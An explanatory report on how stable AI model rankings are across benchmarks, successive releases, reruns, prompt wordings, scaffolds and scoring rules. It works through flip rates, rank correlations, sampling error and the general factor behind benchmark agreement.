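# How stable AI model rankings are across narrow real-world tasks and successive releases

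## What a model ranking is and how its stability is measured

A ranking of AI models lists them in order of their scores on some test, and different tests often produce different orders. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were both on the market in autumn 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests, Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A company that chose a programming model by the overall index alone would have picked the one that ranked lower in software engineering.

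Buyers, engineers and forecasters read model rankings, usually assuming that the order applies to their own work and will last for a while. Whether it does depends on what changes between one ranking and the next, and on how one counts the differences.

### Benchmarks, scores and releases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The marking rules vary a good deal. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their organisation's daily work. They scored the output by the share of items it met on a rubric listing what they would expect from a human employee. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied for the lead at 65%.

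Some benchmarks have no right answers to count. Instead, a person or another AI model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a formula turns many of these verdicts into ratings. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are commonly used. The gap between two models' Elo ratings gives the odds that one model's answer beats the other's.

A general index combines several benchmarks into one score. Version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine, including hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) and work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench v2.1). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the model 61 points on that version and ranks it eighth among 202 models of its class. A September 9 post by Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the same model 53 points and a tie for first place with Fable 5.1. The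 post's results include a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and tests that version 4.1.1 lacks, so the two scores come from different sets of tasks. A score or rank is hard to interpret without knowing the index version and which models were compared.

The models in a ranking also change, because every few months developers release successors to their main models in the same product lines. GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, and by late November 2026 OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra.

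### Three comparisons

A model ranking can be called unstable if it changes when the same models are tested on different tasks, when successive releases are tested on the same task, or when the same models are retested on the same task.

Ranking the same models on different tasks shows whether their order carries over from one kind of work to another. Astra and Fable 5.1, for example, change places between mathematics and programming. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compares the results of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on standard common-sense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require unstated knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request. It uses a rank-based measure because someone who selects a model by its benchmark score needs to know whether high scorers on the benchmark also rank highly on the task. The benchmarks consistently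 helped predict the results of unfamiliar model families on only a few of the eight tasks.

Holding the task fixed while the models change shows how a new release affects an existing ranking. On Terminal-Bench v4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 59% for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's release therefore put OpenAI's current model ahead of Anthropic's, although Sol and Fable 5.1 had not changed. A successor can also do worse than the model it replaces. On GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol.

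When the models and the task both stay the same, any difference between two measurements is noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges mark the answers of ten models ten times, with each judge's version fixed and its deliberate randomness switched off. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still reversed about 5% of its individual verdicts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests. Most of these reversals averaged out, so the same models filled the top places in all ten runs, though neighbours in the middle of the list could swap. Two other judges, both versions of Claude Sonnet, were less steady, reshuffling their own top three or top five in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

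Ayyagari repeated the marking on the same questions. Using new questions also introduces sampling error, so *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes the true ranking, based on ability across all tasks of a kind, from the ranking produced by one finite sample of tasks.

A repeat measurement also has to use the same scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to the provider, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). A difference that large could move a model past most of its competitors, and it comes from the scaffold, not from chance.

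Keeping the comparisons separate matters mainly because noise affects all of them. If two benchmarks disagree about 20% of model pairs, some of that disagreement would have appeared even if the testers had rerun the first benchmark with new questions. Only the remainder reflects a difference between the tasks. Adding questions reduces the noise, but it doesn't reduce a real difference between the programming and mathematics rankings.

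### Rank flips and leader changes

A rank flip occurs when two models' order reverses from one measurement to another. The term also covers reversals between two vendors' current models, as with OpenAI and Anthropic on Terminal-Bench. A leader change occurs when a different model takes first place, which can happen without a flip among the models already on the list.

The leader on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, changed within four weeks of the benchmark's launch. Claude Opus 5.5 led on November 1, 2026 with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26 two models new to the ranking had overtaken it, GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The lead changed because new models entered the ranking, without Opus 5.5 getting worse or any two older models needing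 to trade places.

A new model can also reach first place without displacing the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 joined GPT-6 Astra in first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. Fable 5.1 now had 166 points rather than the 164 in Lee's analysis, but it still ranked below Astra.

On leaderboards based on pairwise votes, the formula fits all the ratings together, so adding or removing one model can change the ratings of the others. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) test how removing a model, among other disturbances, affects this kind of ranking.

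The more useful count depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing between two existing models needs to know how often such pairs flip between a public benchmark and its own work. Someone forecasting which developer will lead next spring needs to know how often the leader changes. A series of strong releases can change the leader many times while the flip rate among existing models stays at zero.

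### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and top-k overlap

The flip rate is the share of model pairs whose order differs between two rankings. Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs these models form, only A/B and D/E change order, so the flip rate is 2/10, or 20%.

Kendall's tau (τ) uses the same count. It is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the number of all pairs:

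τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

If there are no ties, every pair either agrees or disagrees, and the flip rate follows directly from tau:

flip rate = (1 − τ) / 2

A tau of 1 means no pairs flip, a tau of 0 means half of them flip, which is the average for two unrelated orders, and a tau of −1 means one list is the reverse of the other. Ties need separate treatment, and they are common among leading models because published indices round their scores.

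Spearman's rho (ρ) works from places instead of pairs. With n models, and with d for the difference between a model's places in the two lists, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, A, B, D and E each moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. It is a coincidence that 1 − 0.8 equals the flip rate. If the ranking instead changes from A B C D E to C A B D E, two pairs again flip and tau is again 0.6, but C has moved two places and rho drops to 0.7. Because rho's formula squares the moves, one long move lowers it more than several short ones adding up to the same distance, whereas tau depends only on how many pairs flip.

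Top-k overlap is the share of the first k models in one ranking that are also among the first k in the other, regardless of order. In the first example, the overlap is zero for k = 1, complete for k = 2 and k = 3, and three out of four for k = 4. A buyer who plans to try the top three models on a list may care more about this overlap than about rho or tau, which depend on the whole list.

Converting tau to a flip rate makes published figures easier to read. Ayyagari compared the Gemini judge's ranking of ten models on Arena-Hard with the rankings from the two Sonnet judges, and found a tau between 0.42 and 0.64. Changing only the judge therefore flipped 18 to 29% of the pairs, or about 8 to 13 of 45. Some of the answers had been cut off at a length limit, and the values are sensitive to this truncation. Ayyagari also uses "flip rate" for the share of individual verdicts that change between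 runs, which is a different and usually much smaller quantity.

### From a correlation to a flip rate

Many studies report an ordinary correlation r rather than tau or a count of pairs. It measures how closely the scores themselves, not just their ranks, follow a straight line. If the scores on the two tests are jointly normal (each bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them), r alone determines the expected flip rate.

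Pick two models at random and take the difference between their scores on each test. The two differences are also jointly normal, again with correlation r, and the pair flips when one difference is positive and the other negative. An old result, Sheppard's theorem, puts the probability that both are positive at 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). The probability that both are negative is the same. What remains is the probability of a flip:

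expected flip rate = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π = arccos(r)/π

*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the corresponding expected rank correlations as (2/π) arcsin(r) for tau and, for a large number of models, (6/π) arcsin(r/2) for rho.

| Correlation r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 24% |
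| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 40% |

If two rankings have a correlation of 0.5, one in three pairs of models will be in a different order in each, compared with one in two if the rankings were random.

Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of real benchmarks. This rho corresponds to an r of about 0.75, and so to a flip rate of about 23%. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, had a median rho of 0.79, which converts to a flip rate of about 20%. Pairs from different categories had a median of 0.68, or about 25%. These figures are rough, partly because some pairs had as few as five models in common.

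Small samples also limit the formula, because it gives an average flip rate and a single comparison can fall far from it. An r of 0.73 gives an average flip rate of 24%. By the variance formula in Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation is about nine percentage points with ten models and about two and a half with a hundred. Two studies of ten models each could therefore report flip rates of 15% and 33% even if the underlying correlation were 0.73 in both.

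### Why the leader can change when the correlation is high

A correlation averages over the whole list, so it can stay high even when first place changes. If two rankings of ten models differ only in the order of the top two, one of the 45 pairs is reversed, tau is 0.96 and rho is 0.99. If the leader drops to fourth and the next three models each move up one place, tau is still 0.87 and rho 0.93.

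The flips also do not fall evenly. Under the same normal model, the chance that a pair flips depends on how far apart the two models were on the first test. Write g for that gap, in standard deviations of the scores of all the models, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. Then

chance of a flip = Φ(−rg / √(2(1 − r²)))

For r = 0.9, the chance that a pair flips is 44% when the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, 7% when it is one standard deviation and 0.2% when it is two. The overall figure of 14% averages many pairs that almost never flip with some that flip almost half the time, often including the models competing for first place.

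*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored five benchmarks with an emphasis on questions that show little sign of favouring one developer's family of models over another. The overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of the five benchmarks, models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places more often than they would with a matched random choice of questions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing fewer than 1% of the votes on pairwise leaderboards could replace the top model. They picked those votes for maximum effect, so their result doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

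Including models of very different ability in a study can raise the correlation further without making first place any more stable. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank those two in the same order, and every such pair raises the correlation. A correlation raised this way doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

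Another reason would apply even if every score were free of noise. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains it with a toy example in which wealth depends on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. The few most intelligent people are, on average, only ordinarily conscientious. People slightly less intelligent are far more numerous, so some of them will also be exceptionally conscientious. The richest person will probably come from this larger group, which makes the most intelligent person unlikely to be the richest. Intelligence still predicts wealth, and *Why the tails come apart* notes that a more intelligent person will probably be richer than a given person one step below.

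The same reasoning applies to models if performance on a narrow task depends partly on general ability and partly on how well a model suits that task. The leader of a general index is then likely to beat any one competitor on the task, but it is less likely to beat all its close competitors at once, because only one of them needs to suit the task unusually well to outperform it.

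## How sampling error and scoring rules reorder models

Two unchanged models can swap places in a ranking because of sampling error, or because the people who run the leaderboard change how they combine scores, how they word prompts or which scaffold they use.

### How often the weaker model wins by luck

Suppose model A can solve 70% of all tasks of a certain kind and model B 64%, and a tester tries both on the same 50 tasks. A result on one task is 1 or 0, and for a success rate p its variance is p(1 − p), which gives 0.21 for A and 0.2304 for B. If the two models succeed and fail independently of each other, the variances add up, and averaging over 50 tasks divides the sum by 50:

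variance of the difference = (0.21 + 0.2304) / 50 ≈ 0.0088

The square root is 0.094, so the measured difference typically strays about 9.4 percentage points from the true 6. The true gap is therefore only 0.06/0.094 = 0.64 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, the measured difference has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−0.64), or about 26%. (This splits exact ties, about 7% of cases, evenly between the two models.)

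Real models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, which makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores together. With a correlation ρ between the two models' results, the variance becomes

(0.21 + 0.2304 − 2ρ√(0.21 × 0.2304)) / 50

For ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.0044, the standard deviation falls to 6.6 points, and the chance that B scores higher is Φ(−0.90), or about 18%.

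Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the order. With ρ = 0.5, about 11 of the 50 tasks fit that description, and on average A solves seven of them and B solves four. If B rather than A solved two of those seven, B would lead.

Reducing the risk to 5% would take about 330 tasks if the results are independent and about 166 if they correlate at 0.5. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the true gap, so a 2-point gap requires roughly nine times as many as a 6-point gap.

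### The winner's curse on 14 leaderboards

Sorting a long list of models by score adds another problem. The model in first place is usually there partly because it is good and partly because the tasks happened to suit it, so its score is probably too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* measures it on 14 leaderboards covering software repair, customer service and general requests. The method has four steps:

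1. Take the table of results, with a row for each task and a column for each model, and draw rows at random with replacement. Some tasks come up twice and others not at all. Each row keeps all the models' results together, which preserves the correlation between them. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, a draw has 268 rows.
2. Rank all the models again on the drawn tasks, and repeat this 5,000 times.
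3. List the places each model took and cut off a tenth at either end. What remains is the model's 80% rank interval.
4. Start the leading tier with the model in first place and go down the list. Add each model as long as at least one place lies in its interval and in those of all the models already in the tier. The first model that fails this test closes the tier.

SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries in February 2026, each a model together with its scaffold, and two of them shared first place with 79.2%. Both used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus. The two entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the entry in third place came first in 26.4%. The leading tier held 13 entries. On 12 of the 14 leaderboards, it held more than one:

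| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 19 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 13 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 2 |
| LiveBench, all categories together | 318 | 81 | 1 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 1 |

The size of a tier depends on the settings. Using 95% intervals instead of 80% expands the SWE-bench Verified tier from 13 entries to 24. Drawing 268 tasks instead of the full 500 also adds noise, which widens the intervals somewhat. But an entry that ranks first in only 30% of draws would not be a clear winner under any setting.

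Based on the same draws, luck adds an estimated 0.9 points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than that, so on their own they were weak evidence that the new leader was better. To check the method, *SOTA or Luck?* also picks winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scores them on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.4 points, and correcting for luck reduced the difference to 0.7.

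All of this concerns only the choice of tasks. The method treats the models' answers as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from rerunning the models or the judges.

### A benchmark with a firmer order

Some benchmarks separate the leader from the rest. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 multiple-choice problems from current materials research, each about what a real study found. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, GPT-6 Sol scored 51.4%, and the other three general-purpose models in the analysis scored between 45.0% and 47.6%. When Chen and colleagues resampled the problems 10,000 times, Astra came first in 97% of the samples.

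The set is smaller than SWE-bench Verified, and Astra's lead over Sol is only 2.3 points, yet the order holds up better. This is partly because there are five models instead of 173, so fewer could move ahead by chance. The two GPT-6 models must also succeed on largely the same problems, since a gap of this size would have reversed in about a quarter of the draws if their results had been independent.

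Even so, a direct test that shuffled Astra's and Sol's scores on each problem found no significant difference between them at the usual 5% level. This is compatible with the 97%, because the remaining 3% corresponds roughly to a two-sided probability of 6%. Astra's lead over the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 was significant. First place also depends on which models are included, because a small open model that Chen and colleagues trained specifically for materials science scored 55.4%.

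### What short test sets can distinguish

Companies that test models on their own work often have only a few dozen examples. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how reliably such short sets rank models. They took large benchmarks with known results for hundreds of open models, selected between 10 and 1,000 questions, and counted how often two models ranked in the same order as on the full benchmark. Their main measure is the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which the short set orders them correctly at least 80% of the time.

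With 10 randomly chosen questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, the smallest reliable gap was 20 points. Choosing the questions more carefully helps at this size. One method picks questions that represent clusters of similar ones, and with 10 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro, the best method achieved a gap of 3.5 points. But these methods need many other models' earlier results on the same questions, which a company rarely has for its own tasks. With about 250 questions or more, random choice did about as well as any of these methods, and the gap was 2 points or less.

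Models with similar scores are harder to rank. Among 32 models of the same size (8 billion parameters), 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no method could order such pairs reliably with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points. These models are older than the ones buyers compare now, but sampling error affects newer models in the same way. A set of 25 examples can rule out a clearly unsuitable model but will rarely settle the choice between the top two.

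### How many tasks a benchmark really has

The calculations so far treat every task as independent evidence. Tasks are often related, though, because many questions come from the same subject or source, and a model that is good at one of them tends to be good at the others.

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models using their results on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as independent produced a very clear ranking, but it is certain only for those exact questions. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, which is the right choice if the next task will come from a new subject, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been in fourth place.

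A similar problem affects GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard for models that predict how a series of measurements will continue. It tests each entry on 97 configurations drawn from only 28 datasets, and sorts entries by their average rank. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) calculated that two entries would have to differ by 6.8 places in average rank for these datasets to detect the difference with 80% probability. The typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91 places, and detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets. By contrast, BOOM, another forecasting leaderboard, has 2,554 separate series and distinguished all nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. When Sikder and Pillutla grouped those series into 23 domains, only five of the nine pairs remained distinct.

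### How a new entrant reverses two old models

GIFT-Eval's rule for combining results also reorders models, independently of sampling error. It ranks all entries on each configuration and then averages each entry's ranks, so an entry's average depends on which other entries are on the list.

When models are ordered by average rank, adding a new model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/5 = 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Model C is then added. It comes last on the three tasks A won, so A and B keep their ranks there. On the other two, C finishes between B and A, which moves A down to third. A's average rises to 9/5 = 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, even though neither model's own results have changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks.

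Sikder and Pillutla replayed GIFT-Eval's history to see how often this happens, counting only pairs of models that were in the top ten before an update and whose own results had not changed. New arrivals reversed 20 such pairs, in 14 of 141 updates. For example, on September 7, 2026, three new entries from unrelated organisations completely reversed the order of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent, whose average ranks went from 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 to 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15. Another time, two versions of the same vendor's model traded places when a new entry arrived and traded back a week later. Across four forecasting leaderboards, rules of this kind reversed 43 pairs in 31 of 226 updates.

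Sikder and Pillutla examined an alternative that divides each model's error by that of a simple standard forecast and takes the geometric mean over all configurations. Each model's score uses only its own results, so adding a new model cannot reverse the order of two existing ones, and no pairs reversed in the replay. However, unlike ranks, error ratios don't limit how much one dataset can count. Under the geometric mean, a single dataset supplied more than half of the estimated variance in 28 of the 45 pairs in GIFT-Eval's top ten, compared with three pairs under average ranks.

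The choice of scoring rule can also affect rankings more than any new entrant. One model placed 43rd by average rank and 7th by geometric mean. These are forecasting models, not language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any leaderboard that averages ranks or counts how often one model beats the others.

### Diverse tasks make the total less stable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this effect to a well-known result about elections. They treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies to every benchmark that combines rankings from at least three tasks for at least three models. No such benchmark can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of results:

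- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

Benchmarks that average ranks or win rates meet the first two conditions and break the third.

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids the theorem, but it requires deciding how much each task should count. These weights make little difference if all the tasks rank the models the same way, but they can decide the order if the tasks disagree. Zhang and Hardt tested this on seven benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but should not change their order on it. Then they searched for the combination of these changes that would reorder the overall ranking most.

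On GLUE, whose language tasks resemble each other, the worst mixture of random answers flipped 11% of the model pairs. On OpenLLM, which combined common sense, mathematics and science questions, it flipped 54%. Across the benchmarks, the disagreement between tasks correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs that could flip. The correlation was lower (0.61) on eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, where the search added weaker models to the list instead of adding random answers. Both searches look for the worst case, so they don't show how far a ranking usually moves.

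Benchmark makers therefore cannot solve this problem by adding more kinds of tasks. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 39 models for the German public sector. Some of their own datasets had only 40 examples, while public ones had more than 800. They gave each dataset the same weight, which left 16 models in the leading tier for question answering. Weighting the datasets by size would have given a more precise ranking, with only four models in that tier, but for somewhat different work. They kept the equal weights because their own small datasets were closest to the work of German offices and less likely to have been in the models' training data.

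### Prompt wording

Dalerci and colleagues also tested whether prompt wording affects the ranking. They had 15 of the models summarise 850 European legal documents with three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's usual one, and one that specified four sections. Kendall's tau between the rankings from different prompts averaged 0.615 over three quality metrics. By the conversion in the previous section, this is a flip rate of about 19%, or 20 of the 105 pairs. When they averaged the three metrics into one score, tau rose to 0.683, a flip rate of about 16%.

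Individual models moved by up to ten places on one metric. Most of the large moves were in the middle of the list, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in the score is enough to pass several others. The best and worst groups stayed apart under all three prompts. These results cover one summarising task in one language, and summarising, which leaves a model a lot of freedom, is probably more sensitive to prompt wording than a multiple-choice test.

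*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that one small change to the prompt, such as added spaces or typing errors, altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the ranking, even a swap between two neighbouring models, which reverses the order of only one pair in 15.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to the AI judge instead of those to the models. On a question-answering task, tau between the rankings of four models fell to 0.18, a flip rate of 41%, and two of the models swapped first place. The exact figure is uncertain because four models give only six pairs and each ranking rested on 100 examples. Still, the result shows that rewording a judge's instructions can change which of several close models ranks first.

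Averaging over several prompt wordings makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them. In the MMLU data, Neuhof and Benjamini found that the prompts hardly affected the ranking when they averaged over 100 of them, and the same was true with 57. Differences between subjects affected the ranking far more.

### Scaffolds, and why more tasks may not help

Models that work as agents need a scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change their scores by more than a new version does. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. A scaffold changes the order of models only if it helps some more than others.

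Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested this by combining five models with four scaffolds. These are the results of two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude leads with OpenHands and trails with the other three scaffolds. Luck could easily explain its 8-point lead with OpenHands, because the standard deviation from sampling error is about 9 points if the results are independent. Astra's 30-point lead with PI is more than three standard deviations. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, with a standard deviation of about 12, and this is also too large for luck. So the scaffold clearly affects how far Astra is ahead of Claude, but these 63 tasks don't establish that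 Claude is the better model with OpenHands. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports rankings that reverse when the scaffold changes.

The run records suggest why some models suit some scaffolds. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs on two of the benchmarks ended stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands, so it avoids much of this problem. OpenHands stops a run when the same action fails several times in a row. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept repeating an edit command with a missing part.

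*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by only 0 to 8 points, and just the largest of these differences was clearly more than noise. But the tokens (pieces of text) used per solved task, which largely determine the cost, differed by up to 40 times. Changing the scaffold can therefore reorder models by cost while barely affecting their order by success rate.

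Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for the size of a benchmark. They analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in results came from the models, the tasks, the scaffolds and their combinations. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For t tasks and s scaffolds it is

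reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because particular tasks suit particular models, S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but doesn't change S/s. If M and S are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks the testers add.

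On the nine benchmarks, unlimited additional tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. The benchmarks rank complete systems, meaning a model with a given scaffold, much more reliably (0.935 to 0.994) than they rank models alone (0.148 to 0.841). Under the normal model of the previous section, these reliabilities imply flip rates of about 3 to 8% for systems and 13 to 37% for models, relative to the order that endless testing would give.

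Most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are rough. Even so, a buyer who will use the same model and scaffold as the leaderboard can rely on its order for those tasks much more than one who will put the model into their own software.

Spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability would rise from about 0.44 on a single benchmark to 0.75 over all nine. This approach suits someone who wants to know which model does best on agent tasks in general, but a buyer with a single narrow task would do better to test more scaffolds on that task.

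### How to check a reported flip

If model A leads on one benchmark and model B leads on another, or the lead passes from A to B the next month, these checks help to decide whether the order has really changed.

1. Confirm that both measurements used the same model versions, reasoning settings and scaffold. Check also that the index has not changed its component tests and that the testers treated refused requests in the same way.
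2. Look at the two models' own scores. If neither has changed and the leaderboard averages ranks or win rates, a new entrant has probably caused the flip. Compare the models on their scores alone.
3. Count the tasks that only A solved and the tasks that only B solved, and call the numbers a and b. Divide the difference a − b by √(a + b). A result above 2 or below −2 is hard to explain by luck. With 7 tasks against 4 the result is 0.9, and with 9 against 2 it is 2.1.
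4. Apply this test to both measurements. A flip needs two real leads in opposite directions. If only one lead passes, the models may simply be close in the other measurement.
5. Count independent sources instead of questions. Two hundred questions about ten documents are closer to ten pieces of evidence than to two hundred, and the test in step 3 will be too confident about them.
6. Allow for the number of pairs. Ten models form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of them will pass the test by luck even if all ten models are equally good. A simple and strict correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs.
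7. Repeat the comparison with two or three other prompt wordings and, if an AI model did the marking, with another judge. For agents, use the scaffold that will run the real work.
8. Decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Neuhof and Benjamini use 2 percentage points as an example and treat models closer than that as equivalent. A flip between two such models can be real and still not be worth the cost of switching.

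## Why rankings on different benchmarks tend to agree

Most benchmarks rank models in broadly the same order. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in programming and science too, even though different people wrote the tests for different purposes. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models that recur across benchmarks.

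### From a table of scores to a general factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles the scores of 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores are available, because testers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive. They averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.42, between a common-sense test and competition mathematics, to 0.96.

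In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, found the same pattern in people's results on mental tests and explained it with a single general ability. Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how much of such a table one dimension can account for:

1. Rescale each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that all benchmarks count equally.
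2. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
3. Find the weights that make these sums differ as much as possible between models. The resulting sum is the first component.
4. Find the next-best weights whose sums don't correlate with the first component. They give the second component, and so on.
5. Divide a component's variance by the number of benchmarks to get its share of the total.

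When two benchmarks correlate at r, the first component is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2, with variance 1 + r. The second is their difference divided by √2, with variance 1 − r. The first component measures how well a model does on both tests together, while the second measures which test suits it better. If r = 0.8, the first component accounts for 1.8/2 = 90% of the total variance.

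If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The share therefore mostly restates the average correlation, and it is somewhat higher when there are few benchmarks.

Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores across the 19 models that had results on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

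In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed data from Artificial Analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which leaves out whatever a benchmark doesn't share with the others. One factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a correlation above 0.76 with it.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories). In a separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied PCA to a wider set of benchmarks, and the first component explained only about half of the variance.

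### Why the estimates range from 50% to 90%

The shares are easier to compare as average correlations and flip rates. The conversion assumes that all benchmarks in a set correlate equally and that scores follow the normal model from the first section.

| Data | Share of variance | Average correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 0.88 | 16% |
| The same, after removing the trend over time | 77% | 0.71 | 25% |
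| 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 0.75 | 23% |
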